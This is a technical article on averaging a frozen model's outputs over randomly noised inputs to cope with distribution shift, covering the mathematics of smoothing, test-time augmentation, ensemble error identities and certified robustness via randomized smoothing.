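# Adding Noise to Inputs at Inference to Make a Frozen Model More Robust to Distribution Shift

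## Frozen models, shifted inputs and noise added at inference

Machine-learning models often lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from the data they were trained on. The usual remedies change the model through more training, better training data or updates to its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. People who cannot or will not change the model can instead add noise at inference, when the finished model is run to get answers. The user makes several copies of an input, perturbs each at random, runs the unchanged model on all of them and combines the outputs into one answer. This requires only the ability to run the model, so it is easy to try on almost any system. It is less clear whether it helps, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as helping.

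### Why a model may be frozen

A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters stay fixed in use. Sometimes users cannot change the parameters, because companies offer many of the strongest models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send inputs to the company's servers and get outputs back. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest form of this, black-box access, in which a user can submit an image and receive a probability for each possible label but knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or training data. Some companies have let customers fine-tune hosted models, which means briefly training them further on the customer's own examples, but they can withdraw the option. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to self-serve fine-tuning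 in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Companies can also retire the hosted models themselves. The version of GPT-5 dated August 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026, and anyone who has tuned a noise setting to that version may have to tune it again for the replacement.

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) point out in *MEMO* that changing how a model trains may be infeasible when training requires heavy computation or uses data that are not public. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) treat a model that is expensive to retrain as effectively a black box, like one behind an API.

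Regulation also favours leaving a validated model alone. Makers of medical devices in the United States must generally submit a new marketing application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a plan that describes the modifications, how it will validate them and what effect it expects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device. These rules do not obviously exempt inference-time noise, because averaging over perturbed inputs changes the device's outputs even when the model's parameters stay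 the same.

### Distribution shift

For inference-time noise, the relevant kind of distribution shift is one in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training inputs but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this covariate shift and distinguishes it from several other kinds. Its example is a driving system that was trained in clear weather and then encounters fog or snow. The objects belong to the same classes but look different. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the distribution of the correct answer y given an input x, does not. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. For example, the same road-surface features that meant "safe" on a dry day mean "unsafe" on a wet one. No treatment of the input can fix this in a frozen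 model, because the input doesn't show that anything has changed.

A natural shift is one that nobody designed to cause errors. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system for reading mammograms on scans of 115,973 women in the United Kingdom. It flagged 6.3% of cases for recall when the images came from an older machine, and 10.9% when they came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. The women scanned on the two machines may also have differed, which could explain part of the gap. A second shift appeared when the team ran the system on live cases in 2023, using a decision threshold set on images from 2016. At two screening services it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of cases, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and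 the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as it had on the old images, so the shift had affected the threshold far more than the ranking. Moving the threshold was simpler than changing the model or its inputs.

An adversarial input, by contrast, comes from somebody who wants the model to err. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a fast recipe for making one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's error, and then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

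x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error, θ its parameters, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ J the gradient, which measures how fast the error changes with each pixel. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints an example in which a perturbation too small to notice made an image classifier relabel a panda as a gibbon. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial inputs that Goodfellow and colleagues made for it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attacker calculates the added pattern from the model itself, so it isn't random, though it can look like static.

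### The procedure

Here f is the frozen model, x is the input, σ is the noise level and n is the number of noisy runs. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n independent samples of random noise, ε₁ to εₙ, most often from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Add each sample to the input, which gives n perturbed copies, x + ε₁ to x + εₙ.
3. Run f on every copy.
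4. Combine the n outputs into one answer, by averaging them, taking a majority vote or taking the median.

With averaging, the answer is

(1/n) · [f(x + ε₁) + f(x + ε₂) + … + f(x + εₙ)]

whereas an ordinary clean run returns just f(x). The noise level has the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and σ is 0.1, about two thirds of the pixels move by less than a tenth of that range. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, set σ as a fraction of each input series' own standard deviation, which lets one setting serve for series on very different scales, and they examined uniform, Laplace, gamma and beta noise alongside Gaussian. Text has no natural σ, since nobody can add 0.1 to a word; random edits or rewrites take the place of noise there.

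The fourth step can change the prediction. Suppose f returns the probability that a photograph shows a cat, and five noisy runs give 0.55, 0.60, 0.52, 0.05 and 0.58. Four of the five runs favour "cat", so a vote returns "cat", but the average is 0.46, so averaging returns "not a cat". One can also include the clean run, as O’Brien and colleagues do when they keep the unaltered text among its rewritten versions.

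Because the noise is random, the same model can give the same photograph different labels each time it is used, most easily when the noisy runs split almost evenly. Theorists therefore work with the smoothed model, an idealised predictor that combines f's outputs over all possible noise. The n noisy runs are an estimate of it, and a larger n gives a better estimate but takes more computation. It also costs more money when the model is behind a paid API. Zhang and colleagues note in *Adapting in the Dark* that a method using n altered copies needs n paid calls for each input, and they give 64 as an example.

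### Methods that resemble it

Noise has been used in training for much longer than at inference. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) added four kinds of noise, including Gaussian and salt-and-pepper, to chest X-rays while training a pneumonia classifier, hoping it would stop relying on imaging quirks that vary between hospitals. In such training, the parameters adjust to the noise. The analysis in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) shows that Gaussian noise then acts as a penalty on curvature, so training favours functions whose output bends less sharply as the input varies. The result is a different model, which users can run once per input, without noise.

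Adding noise at inference does not change the model. There is no reason to expect a model trained only on clean inputs to handle noisy ones well, so each noisy copy adds a second distribution shift to the one the user hoped to correct. The success of adding noise during training is therefore poor evidence that adding it at inference will help.

Test-time adaptation methods instead update the model while it is in use. MEMO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, begins much like the four-step procedure. For each input, it makes several altered copies, runs the model on them and averages the predicted probabilities. Plain averaging stops there, but MEMO then computes the entropy of the average, a measure of uncertainty that is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer. It takes one gradient step on all the model's parameters to reduce this entropy, and the updated model makes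 its prediction on the original input. Because MEMO needs the parameters and their gradients, it can't be used by someone who can reach the model only through an API.

MEMO adapts to each input separately, but many related methods keep updating the model over a long stream of data. Maharana and colleagues warn that such a model can lose what it learned in its original training and can train itself on its own mistakes, since no correct labels are available to check them. A frozen model with added noise avoids both risks because its weights never change.

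Test-Time Noise Tuning is the hardest method to tell apart from inference-time noise, because it keeps the parameters fixed and has noise in its name. The method, described in *Noise is an Efficient Learner for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Hanif and colleagues, 2025), starts from a random pattern and limits it to 1/255 of the pixel range in either direction. It adds this one pattern to an image and 63 random crops and flips of it, and keeps the versions on which the model is most confident. It then adjusts the pattern by gradient so that the model becomes more certain and its internal representations of those versions become more similar. Each adjustment uses the sign of the gradient, as the panda attack did, but with the opposite aim. The final pattern is specific to one image and far from random, and an API user cannot compute it because the gradient has to pass through the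 model.

A search for a helpful perturbation can work through queries alone, but it can also lower accuracy. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang and colleagues tested several such searches, which aimed to lower prediction entropy. A standard set-up takes 28 queries per image. On images with degraded contrast, one search cut accuracy from 32.6% to 4.1% because it found perturbations that made the model confident and wrong. Random noise can lower accuracy too, but it is not selected to make the model more confident.

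### Where the idea came from

Adding noise at inference is a form of test-time augmentation, which means running a model on several altered copies of an input and combining the outputs. The practice began in image recognition. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) traces it to an evaluation that averaged a network's predictions over five crops of each image, taken from the four corners and the centre. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) credits several works, including one by Krizhevsky and colleagues from 2012. The reasoning is that a crop does not change what the picture shows, so disagreement between predictions on different crops is error that averaging can reduce. The right alteration depends on the data. Plankton images usually show a single organism in the middle of a dark background, so cropping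 adds little variety, and the classifier's makers averaged over rotations instead.

Noise is unusual in this family because a very noisy photograph no longer looks like an ordinary one. Flipped and cropped photographs still do, and training has often included them. According to the 2022 work, strong alterations may fail to improve accuracy at test time, whereas flips and crops reliably improve it.

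*Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) lists work that used test-time augmentation to raise accuracy, estimate a model's uncertainty, and attack or defend models. Cohen and colleagues had made the case for random noise as a defense in 2019 with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote under Gaussian noise and comes with a provable guarantee against small changes to the input. In December 2025, Yin and colleagues proposed noise as "inference-time augmentation" for frozen language models, which they used to forecast time series. They observed that noise had traditionally been used in training, and conjectured that perturbing a series before turning it into text would push the model to rely on the underlying pattern instead of the exact digits.

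The arguments for adding noise at inference concern either accuracy on ordinary images or protection from an attacker who can alter the input only slightly. Without further work, neither set of arguments covers a shift such as a new scanner or a foggy road, which may change every pixel by a large amount.

### Stability and accuracy

Researchers use "robust" to describe both stability, meaning that small changes to the input seldom alter a prediction, and accuracy on shifted data. Noise may improve either property without the other. A classifier that labels every scan "healthy" is perfectly stable under any noise but misses every cancer.

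Averaging smooths out disagreement between noisy runs. If the clean input lies in a small region where the model answers wrongly, surrounded by inputs it answers correctly, a vote among noisy copies can correct the error. If nearly all the copies give the same wrong answer, the vote will return it too, and more consistently than a single noisy run would.

Frozen models can be stable and wrong in practice. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise white blood cells on top of each of 15 frozen encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. On images from the same collection as the training images, the classifiers scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that counts missed cells and false alarms and weights every cell type equally. The split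 was by image and not by patient, which may have inflated these scores. On three other collections, with different scanners and laboratories, the scores fell by 34% to 72%.

The DinoBloom encoders barely responded to artificial changes in stain colour, a test usually taken as evidence of robustness. Yet the largest version's score fell from 0.997 to 0.552 on images from a real new scanner, even though those images appear to have been in its pretraining data. The larger versions recognised only 16% to 20% of lymphocytes, one of the main types of white blood cell, and misclassified the rest as neutrophils. Across all the encoders, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.004 to 0.35. Stain colour changes are not Gaussian noise, so the parallel is loose, but these results show that an encoder can be stable under artificial perturbations and still fail under a real shift.

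Stability is also much easier to check than accuracy, because you can count how often the noisy runs agree without knowing the right answer. Measuring accuracy on shifted data requires correct labels for that data, which a laboratory that has just installed a new scanner usually doesn't have.

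## What averaging over noisy inputs does to a model's output

Some models have one numerical output, such as a price forecast or the probability that a scan shows a tumour. Averaging that output over random input noise shifts it from its noise-free value by an amount that depends on how the model's function curves near the input. The noise also makes the output vary randomly between runs, and averaging more runs reduces the randomness in the result. One can work out algebraically when the average is closer to the truth than the noise-free output.

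### How far the average moves

Suppose the input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values, and ε is a list of d independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small noise, a Taylor expansion approximates the output of a noisy run from the function's derivatives at x:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ εᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over all possible noise. Each εᵢ has mean zero, so the terms with a single εᵢ disappear. The products of two different coordinates also average to zero, because the coordinates are independent. Only the squares εᵢ² remain, and each has an average of σ². This leaves

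average of f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) · Δf(x)

where Δf, the Laplacian of f, is the sum of its second derivatives, one for each coordinate. It is positive where the function curves upward on balance, as at the bottom of a valley, and negative where it curves downward, as on a peak. *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (2017), which derives the same expansion for the training of image generators, interprets the Laplacian as a measure of how much a function differs at a point from its local average. Averaging over noise therefore lowers peaks and fills in valleys. It does nothing to a linear model, whose Laplacian is zero everywhere.

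The approximation ignores terms of order σ⁴ and higher, so it is reliable only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the function bends. It can also fail for functions with sharp corners. Many image networks are built from max(0, z), which is straight on both sides of zero, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. At z = 0.1, the Laplacian of max(0, z) is zero, so the formula predicts that the average stays at 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the true average is about 0.25, because many noisy copies land on the other side of the corner.

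An exact result covers these cases when the output is bounded, as a probability is. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) state in *Adversarial Boot Camp* that the Gaussian average of such a function solves the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a material. If the model's outputs were temperatures at each point in input space, the average would be the temperatures after heat had flowed for some time, with more noise corresponding to more time.

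### When the move reduces the error

Let y be the true answer, so that the clean run's error is f(x) − y. Write b for the move, (σ²/2) · Δf(x). The squared error changes by

(f(x) + b − y)² − (f(x) − y)² = 2b · (f(x) − y) + b² ≈ σ² · (f(x) − y) · Δf(x)

where the last step drops b², which is of order σ⁴. The change is negative, meaning that noise helps, only where the error and the curvature have opposite signs. If the model's output is too high, the function has to curve downward at that input. If it is too low, the function has to curve upward.

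For example, let f(x) = x², x = 1 and σ = 0.5. The clean output is 1. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the formula is exact and the smoothed output is 1 + 0.125 · 2 = 1.25. With the same model, input and noise, smoothing can reduce or increase the error depending on the true answer. If the true answer is 1.3, the clean output was too low and the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0025. If it is 0.9, the clean output was already too high and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.1225.

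Even when the move and the error have opposite signs, the move can overshoot. If the true answer is 1.1, an upward move is in the right direction, but the smoothed output of 1.25 is further from 1.1 than the clean output was. The move must also be less than twice the size of the error to reduce it.

A user can estimate the curvature by comparing the noisy average with the clean run. The sign of the error is harder to find because it requires knowing the right answer, and anyone who knew that the model's output was too low could raise it without adding noise. So a general claim that input noise reduces a frozen model's error, such as the one Yin and colleagues make for language models, needs some reason to expect the curvature and the error to have opposite signs.

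Averaging over noisy inputs should improve the output when the model's function is too jagged. If the function has a narrow spike that the true relationship lacks, the output at the top of the spike is too high, and averaging lowers it because the function curves downward there. If the true relationship has a peak and the model has learned a flattened version of it, the function still curves downward, but its output is already too low and averaging lowers it further. Noise therefore tends to help models whose functions curve too much and hurt those whose functions curve too little.

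Probabilities give a simple example of the second problem. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class, averaging over noisy inputs cannot raise that probability and may lower it.

### The randomness of each run

A user with n noisy runs gets only an estimate of the smoothed output, and how rough it is depends largely on the slope of the function. To a first approximation, a noisy run differs from the clean run by Σᵢ εᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Because the εᵢ are independent, the variance of this sum is

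σ² · |∇f(x)|²

where |∇f|² is the sum of the squared slopes over all the coordinates. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. If v is the variance of one run, the expected squared error of the final answer is

(f(x) + b − y)² + v/n

In the example the slope is 2, so the approximation gives a variance of 0.25 · 4 = 1. The exact figure is 1.125, because the curvature contributes a further 2σ⁴. This is large next to the errors that the noise was supposed to fix, as the expected squared errors for the two true answers show:

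| True answer | Clean run | 1 noisy run | 10 noisy runs | 100 noisy runs | Smoothed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 0.115 | 0.014 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.235 | 0.134 | 0.1225 |

When the true answer is 1.3, the average of ten noisy runs is worse than one clean run, even though the smoothed model is much better. The average needs 13 runs to beat the clean run. Using less noise does not remove the need for multiple runs, because the helpful shift in the output and the variance both shrink roughly in proportion to σ². Even with a tiny amount of noise, the average needs at least seven runs to beat the clean run. When the true answer is 0.9, it never beats the clean run, however many runs are averaged.

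The slope and the curvature also explain why noise works differently in training than at inference. In the squared error of a single noisy run, the noise adds two terms of order σ²: the variance, σ²|∇f|², and a sign-dependent term, σ²(f − y)Δf. According to a 1995 theorem by Bishop, which Campbell and colleagues restate, training on noisy inputs with squared error is equivalent, up to higher-order terms, to training on clean inputs with a penalty of σ²|∇f|². The sign-dependent term drops out because a well-fitted model's errors average to zero at any given input. On shifted data, the errors may all have the same sign, so the sign-dependent term no longer cancels and determines whether noise at inference helps.

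Averaging over n random alterations divides the variance by n for any kind of random alteration, not just Gaussian noise. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *RiSE* that the average approaches its long-run value at a rate of 1/√n. That long-run value may not be the right answer, and their system, which locates forged text in images of documents, uses the average only to choose which of up to nine specialised networks to trust. It adds noise to each network's internal features, averages the resulting predictions and measures how confident the average is. It then reports the chosen network's prediction from a run without noise.

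With nine networks on four datasets that differed from the training data, this way of choosing raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, to 0.611, from 0.534 with confidence scores from single clean runs. Averaging over ten noise samples worked as well as a formula that approximates the average directly. Both versions need access to the model's internals.

Retraining is another way to avoid the repeated runs. Campbell and colleagues trained a copy of an image classifier for one more pass through the data so that a single run would imitate the original's average over Gaussian noise. The copy classified an ImageNet image in 0.011 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.093 seconds for the sampling method. Because the copy has new parameters, this method can't be used when the model must stay frozen.

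### Smoothing as a filter

The heat picture suggests that averaging affects fine detail in a function much more than its broad shape. A sine wave makes this exact. Suppose the model's function contains a ripple sin(ωx), where a larger frequency ω means a finer ripple. Then

average of sin(ω(x + ε)) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx)

Averaging over noisy inputs makes a ripple in the model's output smaller without changing its position or frequency. With σ = 0.1, a ripple with ω = 20, which repeats about every 0.31 units, keeps 13.5% of its size. A ripple with ω = 2, which repeats about every 3.1 units, keeps 98%. Averaging therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and keeps low ones. *Smoothing-Based Conformal Prediction for Balancing Efficiency and Interpretability* (2025) includes a lemma that Gaussian low-pass filtering is equivalent to averaging over a large number of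 noisy samples.

The second-order formula breaks down for the fine ripple when the noise is large. It multiplies the ripple by 1 − σ²ω²/2, which is −1 when σ = 0.1 and ω = 20. This would turn the ripple upside down at full size, while the true average nearly removes it. At σ = 0.02 the formula gives a factor of 0.920, close to the true value of 0.923.

Averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of a photograph removes fine detail from the model's function, because it combines the outputs for many neighbouring photographs. Blurring instead averages each pixel with its neighbours in the same photograph, which removes fine detail from the image. The added noise leaves the photograph unchanged on average, since the mean of many noisy copies is the original.

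Smoothing away fine detail helps when the detail is an error the model learned, and hurts when it is part of the true function. Suppose the truth is y = x and the model has learned x + 0.1 · sin(20x). The model's mean squared error is 0.005, and smoothing with σ = 0.1 cuts it to about 0.0001. If the truth also contains the ripple and the model has learned it perfectly, the same smoothing raises the error from zero to about 0.0037. The averaging doesn't use y, so it shrinks the ripple by the same amount in both cases.

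### Small pockets of error and large displacements

To apply the same ideas to a classifier, whose output is a label, we can use a function that equals 1 where the classifier outputs A and 0 elsewhere. The Gaussian average of this function at x is the share of noisy runs that vote for A. For example, a classifier with one numerical input might output A below x = 1 and B above it, except in a thin band from 0.4 to 0.5, where it also outputs B. We consider two inputs whose true class is A, with σ = 0.25.

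The first input is at 0.45, inside the band, so the model wrongly returns B when no noise is added. About 16% of the noisy copies stay inside the band and 1.4% land above 1. The remaining 83% get the answer A, so a majority vote corrects the error.

The other input started at 0.8, where the classifier would have been right, but a new scanner has pushed it to 1.3. Noise has to lower a copy by at least 0.3, or 1.2 standard deviations, to bring it back below the boundary. This happens to about 11.5% of the copies, so the vote returns B. A larger σ would raise the share of votes for A, but never above half, because half of the copies move further from the boundary.

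An attacker limited to tiny changes looks for an error close to a correctly classified input, so adversarial inputs can resemble the input at 0.45. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) describes a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged, samples random points from a cube around the input and combines the labels the classifier gives them. Choosing the cube's size involves a trade-off between robustness to attacks and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

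That trade-off arises partly because correct answers can also occupy small regions. If the band from 0.4 to 0.5 belonged to a rare disease the classifier had learned to recognise, the same 83% of votes would go to the wrong diagnosis. In this example, with σ = 0.25, the majority vote overrides the classifier's answer in any band centred on the input and narrower than about 0.33, whether or not that answer is right.

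The vote at 1.3 is also stable. Nearly nine in ten noisy runs agree on B, which is the wrong answer. That share is still large enough for a valid certified radius, a proven distance within which no change to the input can alter the vote.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.25 along any fixed direction, however many dimensions the input has. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical total length of the noise is σ√d, or about 97. But if a new scanner has pushed an image 0.3 past a flat boundary, only the noise along the direction back across the boundary affects the votes, and they come out as they did with one number. Real boundaries are not flat, which can shift the vote either way. The total length still matters because it measures how far the noisy copies are from anything the model saw in training.

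Experiments are needed to determine how many of a model's errors on shifted data lie in small pockets and how many come from large displacements like those that fog can cause.

### Why beating the noisy runs is not enough

People often justify averaging by analogy with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they combine. The mathematical basis is an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. If f₁ to fₙ are the individual outputs and f̄ is their average, then

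(f̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average output f̄ equals the average squared error of the individual outputs fᵢ minus their spread around f̄. This follows from writing each fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over i. The cross terms cancel because the deviations fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero. The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average output is never larger than the average squared error of the individual outputs.

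This guarantee is useful for separately trained models because the alternative to the ensemble is usually one of its members. The alternative to averaging noisy runs is the clean run, which need not be among them. In the earlier example of f(x) = x² at x = 1, if the true answer is 0.9 and two noisy runs draw +0.5 and −0.5, their outputs are 2.25 and 0.25, with squared errors of 1.8225 and 0.4225. The average error is 1.1225, the spread is 1, and the error of the average is 0.1225. Averaging cuts the typical noisy run's error by almost nine tenths, but the remaining error is still larger than the clean run's error of 0.01.

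In this example, nearly all the error that averaging removed came from the noise. *LoMETab* (2026), which builds ensembles for tabular data, notes that an ensemble's error falls only when the gain in spread outweighs the increase in average member error. Noise increases both, so more disagreement among the runs does not by itself mean lower error.

Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, applies the identity to altered copies of an input. The theorem shows that the expected error of the combined prediction is at most the average error of the individual predictions that go into it. The introduction calls this bound "the average error of an original model", which sounds like a comparison with the clean run. Kimura also shows that if the errors of m runs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, averaging divides the expected error by m. But Kimura notes that the correlations among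 the runs will be very high because they all use one model. Averaging does not remove the error that the runs share.

When a shift has carried an input far past a decision boundary, a frozen model will err on most of its noisy runs, so the errors across runs are not independent. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (Bai, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes independence in an idealised thought experiment, where a model that errs on 10% of views gets all three views wrong only 0.1% of the time.

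Averaging can do worse than the clean run. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that combining predictions over flipped, rotated and recoloured copies consistently lowered accuracy on three medical image benchmarks. Including the unaltered image among the copies reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

A majority vote isn't even guaranteed to do at least as well as a typical noisy run. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, point out that the identity holds only for squared error with an ordinary average, and that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They show that when the score counts wrong labels, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answers. When the toy classifier's input is 0.45, a single noisy run is right 83% of the time and a majority vote of five is right 96% of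 the time. At 1.3, a single run is right 11.5% of the time and the vote only about 1.3%.

Bai and colleagues also give a formula that uses the clean run as its baseline. It covers the simplest case, a two-class problem in which the user averages one clean prediction and one altered prediction, each +1 or −1. The change in error is the sum of an accuracy gap, which is positive when the altered run is less accurate, and a diversity term, which becomes more negative as the two runs disagree more often. They count a wrong answer as an error of 1 and a tie as ¼, so averaging reduces error if the altered run corrects more than one of the clean run's errors for every three correct answers it changes to wrong ones.

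That test is lenient because it penalizes a tie much less than an error. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, the clean run gets 100 wrong, and the altered run corrects 40 of those but gets wrong 100 that the clean run got right. Averaging the two runs lowers the total penalty from 100 to 95, so it helps by this measure. But the 140 inputs on which the runs disagree are all ties, and if a user who needs a label settles them by coin flip, the expected number of wrong answers rises from 100 to 130.

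## Guarantees for a single input

Averaging noisy runs is not generally guaranteed to give a smaller error than the clean run. A majority vote under Gaussian noise does have a stability guarantee. If the noisy runs agree strongly enough, no sufficiently small change to the input can alter the smoothed model's label. Lecuyer and colleagues proved an early guarantee of this kind using inequalities from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee possible when only the frequency of each label under noise is known.

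### The theorem

Suppose that, over all possible noise at level σ, the frozen classifier f gives an input x the label A most often, with probability pA, and the runner-up with probability pB. The theorem states that the smoothed model returns A for every input closer to x than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Distance here means straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share of the votes into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

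Suppose σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 · 2.56 = 0.32. When there are only two labels, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

More noise enlarges the radius only if the top class keeps a large enough share of the votes. If doubling σ to 0.5 cuts pA from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a neural network of any size or a model behind an API that returns only labels. This generality is the main reason randomized smoothing matters for frozen models.

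### Why it holds

An attacker who changes x by δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. From the vote shares at x, we know how much of the original cloud f labels A, but not where in the cloud the other labels lie. The proof therefore uses the arrangement of labels, consistent with those shares, that would lose A the most votes after the move to determine whether A still wins.

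The worst arrangement puts the other labels at the points that the move makes relatively most common. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about testing which of two distributions a sample came from, shows that no other arrangement does more damage. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original cloud at a point z is

exp(δᵀz/σ² + b)

where b does not depend on z. This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant in every direction at right angles to it. The worst possible classifier is therefore linear: its boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side.

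A flat boundary reduces the problem to one dimension. To give A a share pA of the votes at x, the plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away. After a move of length |δ|, A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.2 can cut A's share from 90% to 68% at worst, and a move of at least 0.32 is needed to cut it to 50%. With more than two labels, the same reasoning limits the runner-up's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). This upper bound equals the lower bound on A's share exactly when |δ| = R.

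The certified radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone, because for any longer move, some classifier with the same shares would change its answer. The actual classifier may be far more stable than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed model that returns the same label for every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that a prediction is fragile.

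### Prediction and certification in practice

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy runs and limit the chance of a mistake, α, to 0.001.

To predict a label, the user runs f on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. The procedure abstains if a statistical test shows that the lead could easily be due to chance. The probability that it returns a label other than the smoothed model's is at most α. With α = 0.001 and 100 runs split between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes to avoid abstention. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 runs were on images that the smoothed model misclassified. An attacker can also try to cause abstentions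 by moving an input to a point where the top two labels are nearly tied.

Certifying a radius takes more runs:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the paper, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on a much larger number of fresh copies, 100,000 in the paper, and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from this count, a value that pA exceeds with probability at least 1 − α.
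4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the top label may have won the first count partly by luck, and reusing those copies would then overstate its popularity. Step 4 assumes that all the remaining votes went to one runner-up. This assumption can only make the radius smaller, and Cohen and colleagues observed that it was usually close to the truth.

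The confidence bound reduces the certified radius. In the earlier example, if 900 of 1,000 noisy runs return A, the bound on pA is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.28 instead of 0.32. Even if all n runs return A, pA may be below 1, because a rare different answer may not have appeared yet. In that case the bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius as follows.

| Noisy runs, all in agreement | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
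|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million runs. Certification is slow even with the usual 100,100 runs. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, against 0.15 seconds for a prediction with 100 runs. *RRISE* (2026) gives a time of more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images. A customer of a paid API would have to buy 100,100 runs to certify one input.

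### Results on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a proven radius at least that large. The abstract of the conference talk by Cohen and colleagues reports 59% on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 length below 57/255 (about 0.22), with pixel values from 0 to 1. The full paper's headline figure is 49% at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet.

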